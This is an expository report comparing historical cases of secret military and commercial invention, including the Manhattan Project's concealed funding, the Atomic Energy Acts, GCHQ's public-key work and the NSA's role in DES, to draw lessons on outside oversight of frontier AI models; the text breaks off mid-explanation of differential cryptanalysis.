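# Where advanced AI capabilities first appear and what that means for oversight

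## Military and commercial invention, and what oversight requires

New technical capabilities have first appeared in several kinds of institution. Governments built the first atomic bombs and did much of the early work in modern cryptography. Companies that sold to the military made the first integrated circuits, and university biologists were the first to splice genes. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) now appears first inside a few commercial laboratories, whose staff work with it before governments or the public see it. Where a capability starts affects how others can supervise it, because the institution that has it knows things that others can learn only by asking, paying or compelling disclosure.

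Economists and defense analysts have argued for decades about whether inventions pass from the armed forces to industry or the other way. That is a narrower version of this report's question, and much of the vocabulary comes from that argument.

### Spin-off, spin-on and dual use

Spin-off is the movement of a technology from military or other state research into civilian use. In *Dual Use Technologies* (1990), a lecture to Japanese engineers, Lewis Branscomb called the microwave oven one of the best examples. At the end of the Second World War, the American company Raytheon had 15,000 employees doing military work that was about to end. One of its engineers, whose job was burning in magnetrons (the tubes that generate microwaves for radar), began to wonder what else the heat could be used for. Raytheon sold a few expensive ovens to restaurants, then merged with the refrigerator maker Amana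 because it knew nothing about selling to households. Raytheon waited about fifteen years to make a profit from the ovens.

Spin-on is the reverse, the movement of commercial products into military use. The US Navy's TAC-3 and TAC-4 computers of the 1990s were essentially off-the-shelf Hewlett-Packard machines, according to *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), a review for the Pentagon's research agency.

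A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The usual example is GPS, the satellite navigation system that the military built for targeting and that civilians may also use. In biology and computer security, the term often means instead that a technology can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, a program that finds software flaws helps both engineers who repair them and intruders who exploit them.

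White and colleagues found that people interpreted "dual use" in ways that suited their institutions. Government laboratories liked spin-off, the transfer of military technology to commercial use, because it made their budgets look productive. The Pentagon's civilian leaders preferred spin-on, the military use of commercial technology, because it promised cheaper equipment. A civil research agency could hardly support spin-on, since evidence that companies did the work better would be an argument for closing the agency.

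The direction in which technology flows between the military and commercial sectors can also change as a technology ages. In Branscomb's account, a young technology does something new but is made in small numbers at high cost, and the government is often the first customer. Once it matures, firms compete on price and improve it in small steps for a mass market, and the military takes what it needs from them. Microelectronics had reached this stage by 1990, when the US government bought less than a tenth of the output. Branscomb also thought that technology moved between the sectors less through finished products than through design tools, manufacturing processes and, above all, people. At Hughes, for instance, the same team of engineers built both commercial and military communication satellites.

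### What "first" can mean

Different institutions are often the first to discover something, build it, use it, or buy it in quantity. In the 1950s and 1960s, the government weapons laboratory at Los Alamos bought the first copy of every supercomputer that IBM and Control Data brought out. The government played a larger part in integrated circuits. The Defense Department and NASA guaranteed a market for them at premium prices, according to *The Dual-Use Dilemma* in Issues in Science and Technology.

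Being the first to discover a technology gives a different kind of control over it than being the first to build or use it. Discoverers may have little control once they publish. Builders decide who else can examine the technology. Early users gain the advantage and meet the hazards before anyone else has thought about them. A customer who buys most of the output can write tests and inspections into the contract, which provides oversight without a new law. A government in none of these positions has to rely on legislation, persuasion or the builder's goodwill.

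In AI, the developer of a model is usually also its first user. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, including those that laboratories have built but not released. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, before or without releasing it to anyone outside. Lead time is the interval between when the first institution has a capability and when another body has or examines it. A single model can have different lead times for a government tester, a rival company and the public.

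### The Pentagon's share of the world's research

Research spending is a rough guide to who is well placed to develop a new capability first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021), US defense research accounted for 36 percent of global research and development (R&D) spending in 1960 and 3.1 percent in 2019.

The figure is a product of three ratios: America's share of world R&D, the federal government's share of American R&D, and defense's share of federal R&D. With the report's numbers,

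- 1960: $0.69 \times 0.65 \times 0.81 \approx 0.36$
- 2019: $0.30 \times 0.21 \times 0.49 \approx 0.031$

The Congressional Research Service attributes the fall mainly to faster growth in other countries. That seems right about where most of the new money in the world total came from. But the ratio that shrank most is the federal share of American research. If only that share had changed, the 36 percent would have dropped to about 12; if only America's share of the world had changed, it would have dropped to about 16. So a good part of the fall came from American companies increasing their R&D spending faster than their government did. In constant dollars, federal R&D more than doubled over the period, while R&D funded by American business grew to more than fifteen times its 1960 level.

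It would be easy to read too much into the 3.1 percent. Defense research grew in real terms over these six decades. A little of the decline is bookkeeping, because from fiscal year 2017 the White House budget office stopped counting some late-stage development as R&D. Nor did the United States fall behind other armed forces in this sense. A chart in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and Other OECD Countries' Government Expenditures on Defense R&D* puts the American share of defense research by the governments of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, at 87.8 percent. (China and Russia are not members.)

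The share also counts a billion dollars spent on a cancer drug the same as a billion spent on a radar, whatever either produces. It leaves out purchases, too. Branscomb put American defense procurement in 1987 at $142 billion, compared with $44 billion for all defense R&D, and thought it very likely that procurement had done more than research to stimulate commercial technology. A government that funds a small share of world research can therefore still be the most important customer in a particular market, or lead in a particular weapon. But it loses the automatic right to the results when others pay for the research.

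### The case against spin-off

*Beyond Spinoff* (Branscomb, Carter and colleagues, 1992) argues that spin-off from military research was never an effective way to enrich commercial technology, according to a summary from the bookseller Menrva Books (1992). At best, it was "a weak and expensive substitute" for supporting commercial technology directly. The book challenges the idea, available to American officials for much of the Cold War, that they could treat military research as an industrial policy that came at no extra cost.

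*The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017) sets out the argument that America had two innovation systems that were only loosely connected. Commercial firms make products in large volumes and adjust them every year or few years in response to customers. Defense firms work to a single buyer's specification, in low volumes, on cycles that can last decades. Policy then widened the gap. Classification, export controls and rules on who owns an invention kept information inside the defense system. Demands for extreme performance produced goods that civilians could not afford. The cost of complying with Pentagon accounting rules discouraged new firms from entering, and existing firms had little reason to leave.

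Rosanne Bailey, an Air Force colonel who reviewed the field a year later, wrote in *Dual Use Technology* (1993) that historically little technology had moved "without substantial human involvement", although people in government usually thought of spin-off as free and effortless. The microwave oven is a good example. Besides the fifteen years and the merger, Raytheon had to subsidize a magnetron that cost $135 when the oven's price could cover only $30.

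### Samuels on Japan

Japan offers a comparison for judging whether the American arrangement was wasteful. In *Rich Nation, Strong Army*, Richard Samuels, a political scientist at MIT, argues that the Japanese state developed technology for military strength before 1945, and that its planners put commercial technology first afterwards. *How to Succeed without Really Flying* (Friedman and Samuels, 1993), a detailed study of the Japanese aircraft industry, describes three aims that guided firms and ministries: to master foreign technology at home, to spread it through the economy, and to keep the companies that had learned it in business.

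Military and civilian work mixed at every stage before final assembly. A 1960s survey found that more than 80 percent of the equipment firms used to make military products also made civilian ones. Managers often told Friedman and Samuels that they did not track how military technology spread, because they did not distinguish it from civilian technology. The same companies used automated methods from commercial factories to make fighter parts (spin-on) and aerospace materials to make buses (spin-off). Friedman and Samuels suggested the word "spin-away" for the United States, where the big contractors walled off their defense divisions.

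Japan spent under 100 billion yen a year on defense research while the United States spent more than 5 trillion yen, yet Japanese manufacturers matched or beat American ones in many technologies with military uses.

I would be misleading to treat this as a clean experiment in doing without military research, however.

The United States protected Japan, and Japanese firms built American aircraft under license. During the Korean War, US military orders brought engine technology and quality control to nearly idle factories. Former military engineers had supervised Japan's early export successes in cameras and watches. Some of the civilian technology that Japan adapted for military use had therefore originated in defense spending. The evidence also comes largely from interviews, factory visits and from surveys by an industry federation that wanted more military orders, as the two authors acknowledge.

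### A test with patents

Both accounts rest mostly on cases. For quantitative evidence, Schmid collected every patent filed between 2006 and 2010 by the 35 organizations with the most military patents, including Boeing, Raytheon and the US Navy. The set contained 17,735 patent families (groups of filings for the same invention in different countries), of which 2,112 were military.

The measure of diffusion was forward citations, the number of later patents that cite a given patent as earlier work. The average was 2.3, and 43 percent of the patents had none. Schmid fitted a negative binomial regression, which suits counts as uneven as these:

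$$\ln E[\text{citations}] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \text{controls}$$

Here $M$ is 1 for a military patent and 0 for a civilian one. The controls are the invention's breadth, the number of earlier works it cites, the number of countries where the owner filed, and the year. If military technology is slow to spread, $\beta_1$ should be clearly negative.

Military patents received about 3 percent fewer citations, but the estimate (−0.0315, with a t-statistic of −0.70) is far from statistically significant. The published figures imply a 95 percent interval from roughly 11 percent fewer citations to 6 percent more, so a large gap is unlikely on this measure. Without the American patents, the estimate is about 10 percent fewer citations, with an interval from 21 percent fewer to 2 percent more. This is still not significant, but a real gap outside the United States remains possible. Military patents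 held by government agencies did no worse than those held by firms.

How much damage does this do to *Beyond Spinoff*? Less than it first appears, I think the data allow one to say.

 

The study counts a citation from one missile patent to another as diffusion. Schmid includes such citations deliberately because they also strengthen the firms involved, but as a result the study does not isolate movement into civilian use. The civilian patents come from the same 35 defense suppliers, which holds the type of company constant but would hide any habit that slowed all of those companies' work. The study also omits inventions that stayed secret. It seems to weaken the claim that military knowledge does not spread, at least for knowledge that reaches a patent office. But as Schmid points out, it does not account for cost, so it does not test the other half of the book's complaint, that spin-off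 is an expensive route to commercial technology.

Schmid's guess at an explanation draws on the economist Vernon Ruttan, who argued that military funding had produced an unusual number of technologies with very wide uses, including computers, semiconductors and the Internet. Ruttan estimated that without military funding, the first web browser would have arrived in 2002 instead of 1990. A few such inventions could offset the barriers around other military inventions. Schmid left this explanation for others to test.

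Patent citations can begin only after an owner has disclosed an invention. Oversight is mostly concerned with the period before that.

### Access, competence, authority and independence

Branscomb listed three things needed for a technology to cross between the military and civilian sectors: a legal right to the information, enough experience to absorb it, and an opportunity to apply it. Often only two were present, and very little technology crossed over. Oversight, meaning supervision from outside, similarly requires an overseer with access to the system, competence to judge it, authority to act on that judgment, and independence from the system's owner.

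An outside evaluator can have access to a model without authority over its release. Suppose a company invites an evaluator to spend three weeks with an unreleased model. The evaluator finds that the model can talk a novice through an attack on a water supply, and reports this to the company. The contract gives the evaluator no power to delay the release, and the company releases the model the following Monday.

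Suppose a minister may by law forbid the use of any dangerous model, but has no right to inspect one before it goes on sale. A company trains a model and its staff use it for five months before the minister learns from the launch announcement that it exists. During those months the minister had the authority to forbid its use but no access to it, and so could not have known there was anything to forbid.

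Competence is hard to secure, even for a rich government. Around 1990, Americans disagreed about a radar that Mitsubishi Electric had developed. According to the notes to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Pathways of Technological Diffusion in Japan*, an industry representative called it "soldering iron vintage" and the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, agreed. The Air Force then judged that Japanese radar factories were as modern as any in the United States. These were experienced people assessing a kind of hardware that their own country also made.

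Early access lets a government or an evaluator examine a model before general release. In the United States, the government's testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Early access reduces how long an overseer must wait to examine a model, but whether it also gives the overseer any authority depends on the terms.

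Transparency concerns what the public, the press and legislatures can learn about a system, as distinct from what a cleared inspector or contracted evaluator learns. An inspector who knows a system thoroughly may have no right to tell voters anything about it, and a company may publish hundreds of pages about a model that no outsider has had a chance to check.

An overseer's independence depends partly on who pays it and who can block its reports. A less obvious conflict of interest arises when the overseer is a defense ministry that wants the model for its own operations. The company does not control the ministry, but the ministry has its own reasons to hope that the tests go well. When a state builds the capability itself, as with the atomic bomb, one government can have the access, competence and authority needed for oversight, but independence is hard to achieve.

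## Atomic energy: a capability built inside the state

Nuclear fission was public knowledge before any government had a program to use it. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, at a research institute in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The physicist Lise Meitner, who had worked with them until she fled Germany that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Both pairs published early in 1939, and university laboratories in several countries soon repeated the experiment. It remained unclear whether each fission released enough neutrons to split more nuclei and sustain a chain reaction.

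Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee in New York, saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues on both sides of the Atlantic to keep their neutron measurements out of the journals. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American scientists did not accept the idea at first, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, but the outbreak of war changed minds. In April 1940 the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, set up a committee that got most American scientists to withhold papers on uranium fission.

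The halt in publication was voluntary, and it probably worked because the field was small and many of its members feared a German bomb. But it also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American work on fission had vanished from the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

The first federal money, $6,000 in February 1940, paid for graphite and uranium while Szilard and Enrico Fermi were experimenting at Columbia University, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the program. That June the government's uranium committee came under a new defense research body with military security rules, including compartmentalization, under which each group learned only what its own task required. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of wartime research, got President Roosevelt's permission to find out whether a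 bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but not to start production. On December 28, 1942, with the Army now in charge, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for the Manhattan Project. People who now propose a state-run AI project usually have this program in mind.

### How the War Department hid the cost

The project cost more than $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Leslie Groves, the Army general who ran it, applied compartmentalization "to everyone", including members of Congress. But the executive branch can spend only what Congress has appropriated, so Groves needed Congress to fund the project without asking questions about it.

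For the first year or so, Groves drew on money that Congress had already voted to the War Department under two broad headings, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". The project needed no vote of its own, so the War Department did not have to persuade Congress to fund it. This arrangement stopped working when project leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning in July 1944.

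Roosevelt then told his officials to brief the leaders of both parties. On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. This was almost fourteen months after Roosevelt had approved the plants. In June Stimson and Bush gave the same briefing to four senators: the two party leaders and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations.

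*The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Peter Pry, 2010), a study for a Pentagon agency, quotes Groves on how the arrangement worked in the House. The War Department told Rayburn in advance where it had concealed its request in the appropriations bill, and Rayburn told McCormack and Martin. The three leaders then told selected members of the Appropriations Committee that Stimson and Marshall had discussed the matter with the leadership, and that nobody should question those items. Everyone else heard only the most general reasons.

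Pry uses this history to correct the belief that Congress had no part in the Manhattan Project, and is right about the funding. But Congress's role hardly amounted to oversight, because the seven leaders heard about the weapon from the officials who wanted the money and promised their support immediately. Bush defended this kind of judgment in a 1949 book. He argued that a small-town lawyer in Congress could not assess a bomb, but that successful politicians know whom to trust, and the leaders trusted Stimson. This reasonably explains why Congress paid, but it gives no way to find out whether the trusted person is mistaken.

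Other members also knew more than the number seven suggests. In a February 25, 1945 memorandum to Stimson, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) noted that he and Marshall had testified about the project off the record, in closed sessions of a House subcommittee. Members had heard much more from their constituents, since 120,000 people worked at the sites. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told another subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion. He had declined to answer several further questions, and the subcommittee's members did not object.

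Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the Appropriations Committee, objected to Patterson's request for money. Engel had wanted to inspect the project a year earlier to see whether stories of waste were true, but Patterson had talked him out of it. Now he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson went with Groves to see him and said that the project was the country's most secret and most important, but that even he, Patterson, did not know its nature. Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which would answer the charge of waste without revealing the project's purpose.

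Engel's persistence got him a tour of the uranium plants in Tennessee. In May 1945 he and four other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days there, with Groves as their guide, and came back satisfied. Senators did not get their tour until after Japan surrendered.

### Truman, as senator and as president

The official best placed to investigate was Senator Harry Truman, whose special committee had examined defense contracts since 1941. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Truman began asking about large sums labeled "Expediting Production", but Secretary of War Henry Stimson gave him no information. In June 1943 Stimson told him by telephone that a plant near Pasco, Washington, was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed to leave it alone, although his committee had the power to issue subpoenas. Late that year a *Washington Post* columnist reported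 that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State, and the Office of Censorship had the item withdrawn. When the committee decided to visit Pasco, the War Department refused.

Truman became vice president in January 1945 and still learned almost nothing about the bomb project. His predecessor, Henry Wallace, had known about the uranium research since July 1941, so Roosevelt was not keeping the secret from vice presidents as such. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Truman received his first full briefing on April 25, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death and about fifteen weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves brought a 23-page memorandum, but Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Wellerstein doubts that anyone could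 have absorbed so much new material in that time.

By February 1943, a year before Stimson briefed the Speaker of the House, American counterintelligence agents knew that information from the atomic bomb project's laboratory at Berkeley was reaching Soviet officials.

In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had hesitated over this plan because he feared it might do more harm than good. The request itself showed every editor which subjects were sensitive.

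Secrecy had considerable advantages for those running the project. According to *The Manhattan Project*, it let Groves make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations." But Szilard blamed compartmentalization for an eighteen-month delay, because people who held related facts could not compare them. That figure is hard to check, and Szilard was one of Groves's fiercest critics. However, the physicist James Franck, who thought the Army had to be strict, also saw a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

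### The Smyth Report

Officials had been planning what to tell the public since March 1944, when Bush and the chemist James Conant, another leader of the program, began a correspondence that led to an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The government released it on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth later recalled that Truman made the final decision on the advice of Stimson, Bush, Groves and others. In his diary for August 1, quoted by the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books (2008), Stimson called the two-hundred-page draft "manifestly so big that I cannot possibly read it now".

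In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth addressed scientists and engineers who could explain the bomb to their fellow citizens. In the foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more information than the book contained faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

The Smyth Report described the physics of fission, the organization of the project, and the basic problem of bringing enough material together to explode. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, uses the drafts to show that Groves and Conant cut the work on implosion (the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives that the Nagasaki bomb used), most of the metallurgy, and a good deal of the chemistry. The report gave only two paragraphs to Hanford, the plutonium site that the Truman committee had tried to visit, although the site used a fifth of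 the project's resources. Groves kept metallurgy and chemistry work secret if an average scientist could not do it without the project's special materials.

Groves wanted more names in the report because he feared that scientists who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit in public. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris describes the whole report as a baseline for the thousands of people who were going home and needed to know exactly how much they could say.

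Critics at the time accused Smyth of endangering national security with his report, and Pry says that it helped the Soviet program to separate uranium isotopes. The Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the report "brilliantly misleading" because it dwelt on physics when the harder problems lay in chemistry, engineering and metallurgy. The report could have both helped and misled a rival, since knowing which general approaches succeeded is useful even without the details. However, it was a weak means of holding anyone to account. Smyth had put critical remarks about the choice of the Los Alamos site into his draft, expecting the censors to remove them, and they did.

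### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Truman administration wanted a permanent agency to take over from the Army, and in October 1945 it sent its leading scientists and officials to argue for one before the House Committee on Military Affairs. Representative Charles Clason asked Groves whether, under the proposed bill, Congress would be "out of the picture except as regards appropriations". Groves said yes. This was a fairly accurate description of Congress's role during the war, but a poor argument for a peacetime law.

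The Senate set up a special committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut, which questioned Manhattan Project scientists in late 1945 and produced a different bill. Truman signed it in August 1946. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The Commission owned nearly all the country's fissionable material and the plants that made it. Companies could work on reactors only as its contractors.

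The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which it defined as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing fissionable material and on using it to generate power. Information is ordinarily public until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists and stays secret until the Commission decides that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret". Groves had worked on much the same principle during the war.

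As written, the rule covers even an idea that a private citizen works out without access to government documents. The government tested this in 1979, when it sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication for several months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. No higher court ruled on whether the Constitution permits the state to restrict a private person's ideas about physics in this way.

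Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the Commission. The Act required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which meant volunteering what it was doing while there was still time to object. An ordinary committee has to know enough to ask, and Truman's had not. Three years earlier, the secrets had been confined to seven congressional leaders sworn to silence; now a standing committee had a legal right to them. The Joint Committee could also send bills to both chambers, which joint committees rarely can.

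### Private reactors and the 1954 Act

By the early 1950s the government monopoly looked like an obstacle to nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and own reactors under license from the Commission, and gave them a way to obtain the Restricted Data they needed. The state kept control of weapons, and it continued to own the fuel until 1964. The Act made the Commission responsible for setting safety standards, inspecting plants and judging license applications, but also for encouraging the industry's growth.

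The conflict between these jobs appeared almost at once. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a reactor between Detroit and Toledo, a fast breeder that would make more fissionable material than it burned. The Commission's own safety advisers wrote that they did not have enough information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. The Commission kept their letter from the public and issued a construction permit that August.

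The Joint Committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, was furious, and in 1957 Congress required the Commission to publish its safety advisers' reports and hold public hearings on reactor licenses. The same law, the Price-Anderson Act, also made the industry a safer investment by capping what it would have to pay after an accident.

In the 1950s nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the Commission or its contractors, so a separate regulator would have had trouble finding staff. That gave defenders of the combined agency a serious argument, but it weakened as the industry grew. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the Commission's approach to environmental review made "a mockery" of the law. At hearings the following year, some of the Commission's own experts testified that they had doubts about the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor's core after an accident. In 1974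 Congress split the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while research and promotion went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

### The Joint Committee as overseer and advocate

Few legislative committees have known as much about a secret program as this one did, and it could act on what it knew. In 1957 it held long public hearings on fallout from weapons tests, giving outsiders evidence the Commission had been slow to provide. In 1960 some of its members toured American nuclear bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs, with little more than a lone sentry to stop a foreign pilot from taking off. An overseer limited to written reports from Washington would probably have missed this security problem. The members' report to President Kennedy helped lead to electronic locks on the weapons.

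The case against the Joint Committee is that it wanted to expand the atomic programs it supervised. In December 1945, before the committee existed, McMahon was already urging the Navy to plan for atomic war at sea without waiting for tests of what the bomb did to ships, though he also insisted that independent scientists attend those tests so that nobody could accuse the Navy of skewing the data. In 1949, as the committee's chairman, he pressed Truman to approve a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which the Commission's scientific advisers and a majority of its commissioners opposed. In 1956 members of the committee backed a bill to make the Commission build power reactors itself, because they thought private industry was moving too slowly.

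Local interest contributed to the Joint Committee's enthusiasm for the program. Anderson came from New Mexico, the home of Los Alamos, and Henry Jackson, another influential member, came from Washington, the home of Hanford. Secrecy probably made the problem worse, since colleagues without the committee's information could not easily tell when it was wrong. Pry, who admires the early committees, sees the same enthusiasm as foresight, which is hard to dispute in the case of nuclear submarines. But a committee can have good technical judgment and still be a poor check. The Joint Committee had access, competence and a great deal of authority, though it lacked independence from the program.

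Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. In *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, Representative John Garamendi (2026) complains that Congress again defers to a "nuclear priesthood." He writes that members dictate small details of weapons programs but seldom question the strategy behind them, and that they failed to hold hearings on the Sentinel, a new missile that was far over budget and severely delayed. He lists the division of responsibility among committees as one possible obstacle to oversight.

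## Cryptography: secret discovery and public rediscovery

The American government once had a near-monopoly on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of classified lectures for newcomers to the National Security Agency (NSA), dates it from the early 1950s to about 1970. It lasted without a law like the Atomic Energy Act because hardly anyone outside government studied the subject or wanted to buy the results.

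The NSA intercepts foreign communications, protects American ones and, in 2026, runs classified tests of AI models. Its first two jobs conflict whenever strong encryption goes on sale, because a cipher that protects an American bank protects a foreign ministry just as well.

Starting in the mid-1970s, university researchers discovered two important methods that people with security clearances already knew. Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secret messages. Differential cryptanalysis is a way to break ciphers. While it stayed secret, nobody without a clearance could properly judge the encryption standard that American banks used.

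### Encryption without a shared secret

A conventional cipher uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so both parties must have the key beforehand. Making and delivering keys occupied an entire NSA office. In public-key cryptography, the recipient has two related keys, publishes one, and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

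This requires a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is hard. Suppose the recipient secretly picks the primes 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the third power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

$$4^3 = 64 \equiv 31 \pmod{33}$$

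The recipient recovers the message with a private exponent, 7:

$$31^7 \equiv 4 \pmod{33}$$

The private exponent is 7 because $3 \times 7$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, and calculating 20 requires the two primes, 3 and 11. Factoring 33 is easy, but the work needed to factor a product of two primes grows very quickly with their length.

This is the RSA method, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who invented it at MIT. A related method, by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford, lets two people agree on a key over a line that others can hear. They openly share a prime $p$ and a base $g$. One picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the other picks a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$, and both can then compute the key, $g^{ab} \bmod p$. An eavesdropper who sees both transmissions has no easy way to compute the key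 from them.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found all of this earlier. They called it "non-secret encryption".

| | At GCHQ, in secret | In public |
|---|---|---|
| The general idea | James Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| The method based on factoring | Clifford Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

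GCHQ began releasing its papers in December 1997, less than a month after Ellis died. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

GCHQ had a lead of almost seven years on the idea and less than four on the RSA method, but it made little use of either. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that non-secret encryption was at last being considered for practical use, but that many people feared spoofing, in which an impostor sends a message under someone else's name. The public inventors addressed this with the digital signature, which the sender makes with a private key and anyone can check with the public one. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that signatures did not occur to the British because the problems of business and personal messages are not obvious to people securing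 an army. At the NSA, Boak was still listing drawbacks in 1981, including that keys would have to be about 1,000 bits long and that senders could not read back their own messages. The agency later used the RSA technique in its secure telephones.

Henry Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reported in *Stanford Magazine* that the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without classified material but still considered their technique classified. The agency had reviewed and approved the federal grant that Rivest used to develop RSA, because the proposal was so general that nobody saw what might come of it. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, some 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

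### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. The Bureau intended to publish the whole design, so that security would depend only on keeping the key secret.

The National Bureau of Standards' first request for an encryption algorithm produced nothing suitable. IBM had developed a family of ciphers called Lucifer for bank cash machines. According to a partly declassified internal NSA history, the agency had started work on its own algorithm when one of its officials learned that Walter Tuchman of IBM was adapting Lucifer for general use. The NSA gave Tuchman a clearance and brought him in to work with its staff. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

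NSA officials had disagreed about whether to help. Some held that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading other people's. Once the agency had committed to helping, the debate turned to limiting the damage. A single dominant standard was attractive because it might drive out competing ciphers and leave the NSA with fewer to worry about.

The agency also wanted a shorter key. IBM's design had 64 bits, the NSA asked for 48, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 256 times as many keys to try as under the NSA's proposal, and 1/256 as many as under IBM's. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the agency's director in July 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs decades later that the aim was privacy against anyone except "a country with a dedicated effort and capability to break the codes".

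Diffie and Hellman campaigned against the 56-bit key. There are $2^{56}$ such keys, about 72 million billion, and trying them one by one takes $2^{55}$ trials on average to find the right one. At a workshop in August 1976, Bureau officials said this would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most attendees thought a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for about $130,000 that took four and a half days on average. NIST's retrospective *Data Encryption Standard* concedes that the critics were right about the pace of electronics.

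Outsiders could have this argument because it needed only arithmetic and a guess about chip prices. They were much less able to argue about the substitution tables.

DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. In each round, bits of the message mix with bits of the key and pass through eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The tables are the only nonlinear part of DES. Without them, an attacker could write the cipher as linear equations and solve for the key. The Bureau published every entry in the tables, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen the entries.

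The Bureau held a second workshop, on the mathematics of DES, on September 21 and 22, 1976, according to the report by Branstad, Gait and Katzke. The participants concluded that the algorithm was sound, but some objected that they could not assess it fully while IBM withheld its design criteria. IBM replied that NSA testing had revealed sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss. Tuchman said at one of the workshops that he had changed the tables to meet a security requirement he had not known about. Some critics suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read anything encrypted with DES.

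### Why outsiders could not judge the tables

Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables, explained IBM's silence in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and arranged the tables to resist it. After talks with the NSA, it was agreed that publishing the criteria would reveal the method, which works against many ciphers, and deprive the United States of an advantage over other countries.

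An attacker who has a message and its encrypted form cannot follow it through DES, because unknown key bits mix in at every table. The mixing operation is exclusive-or, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Differential cryptanalysis follows two messages at once. If $a$ and $b$ are the message bits that reach a table in the two cases, and $k$ is the key bits, the difference between the table's two inputs is

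$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

Because the key cancels out, an attacker who chose both messages knows how the inputs to the first round's tables differ without knowing either input.

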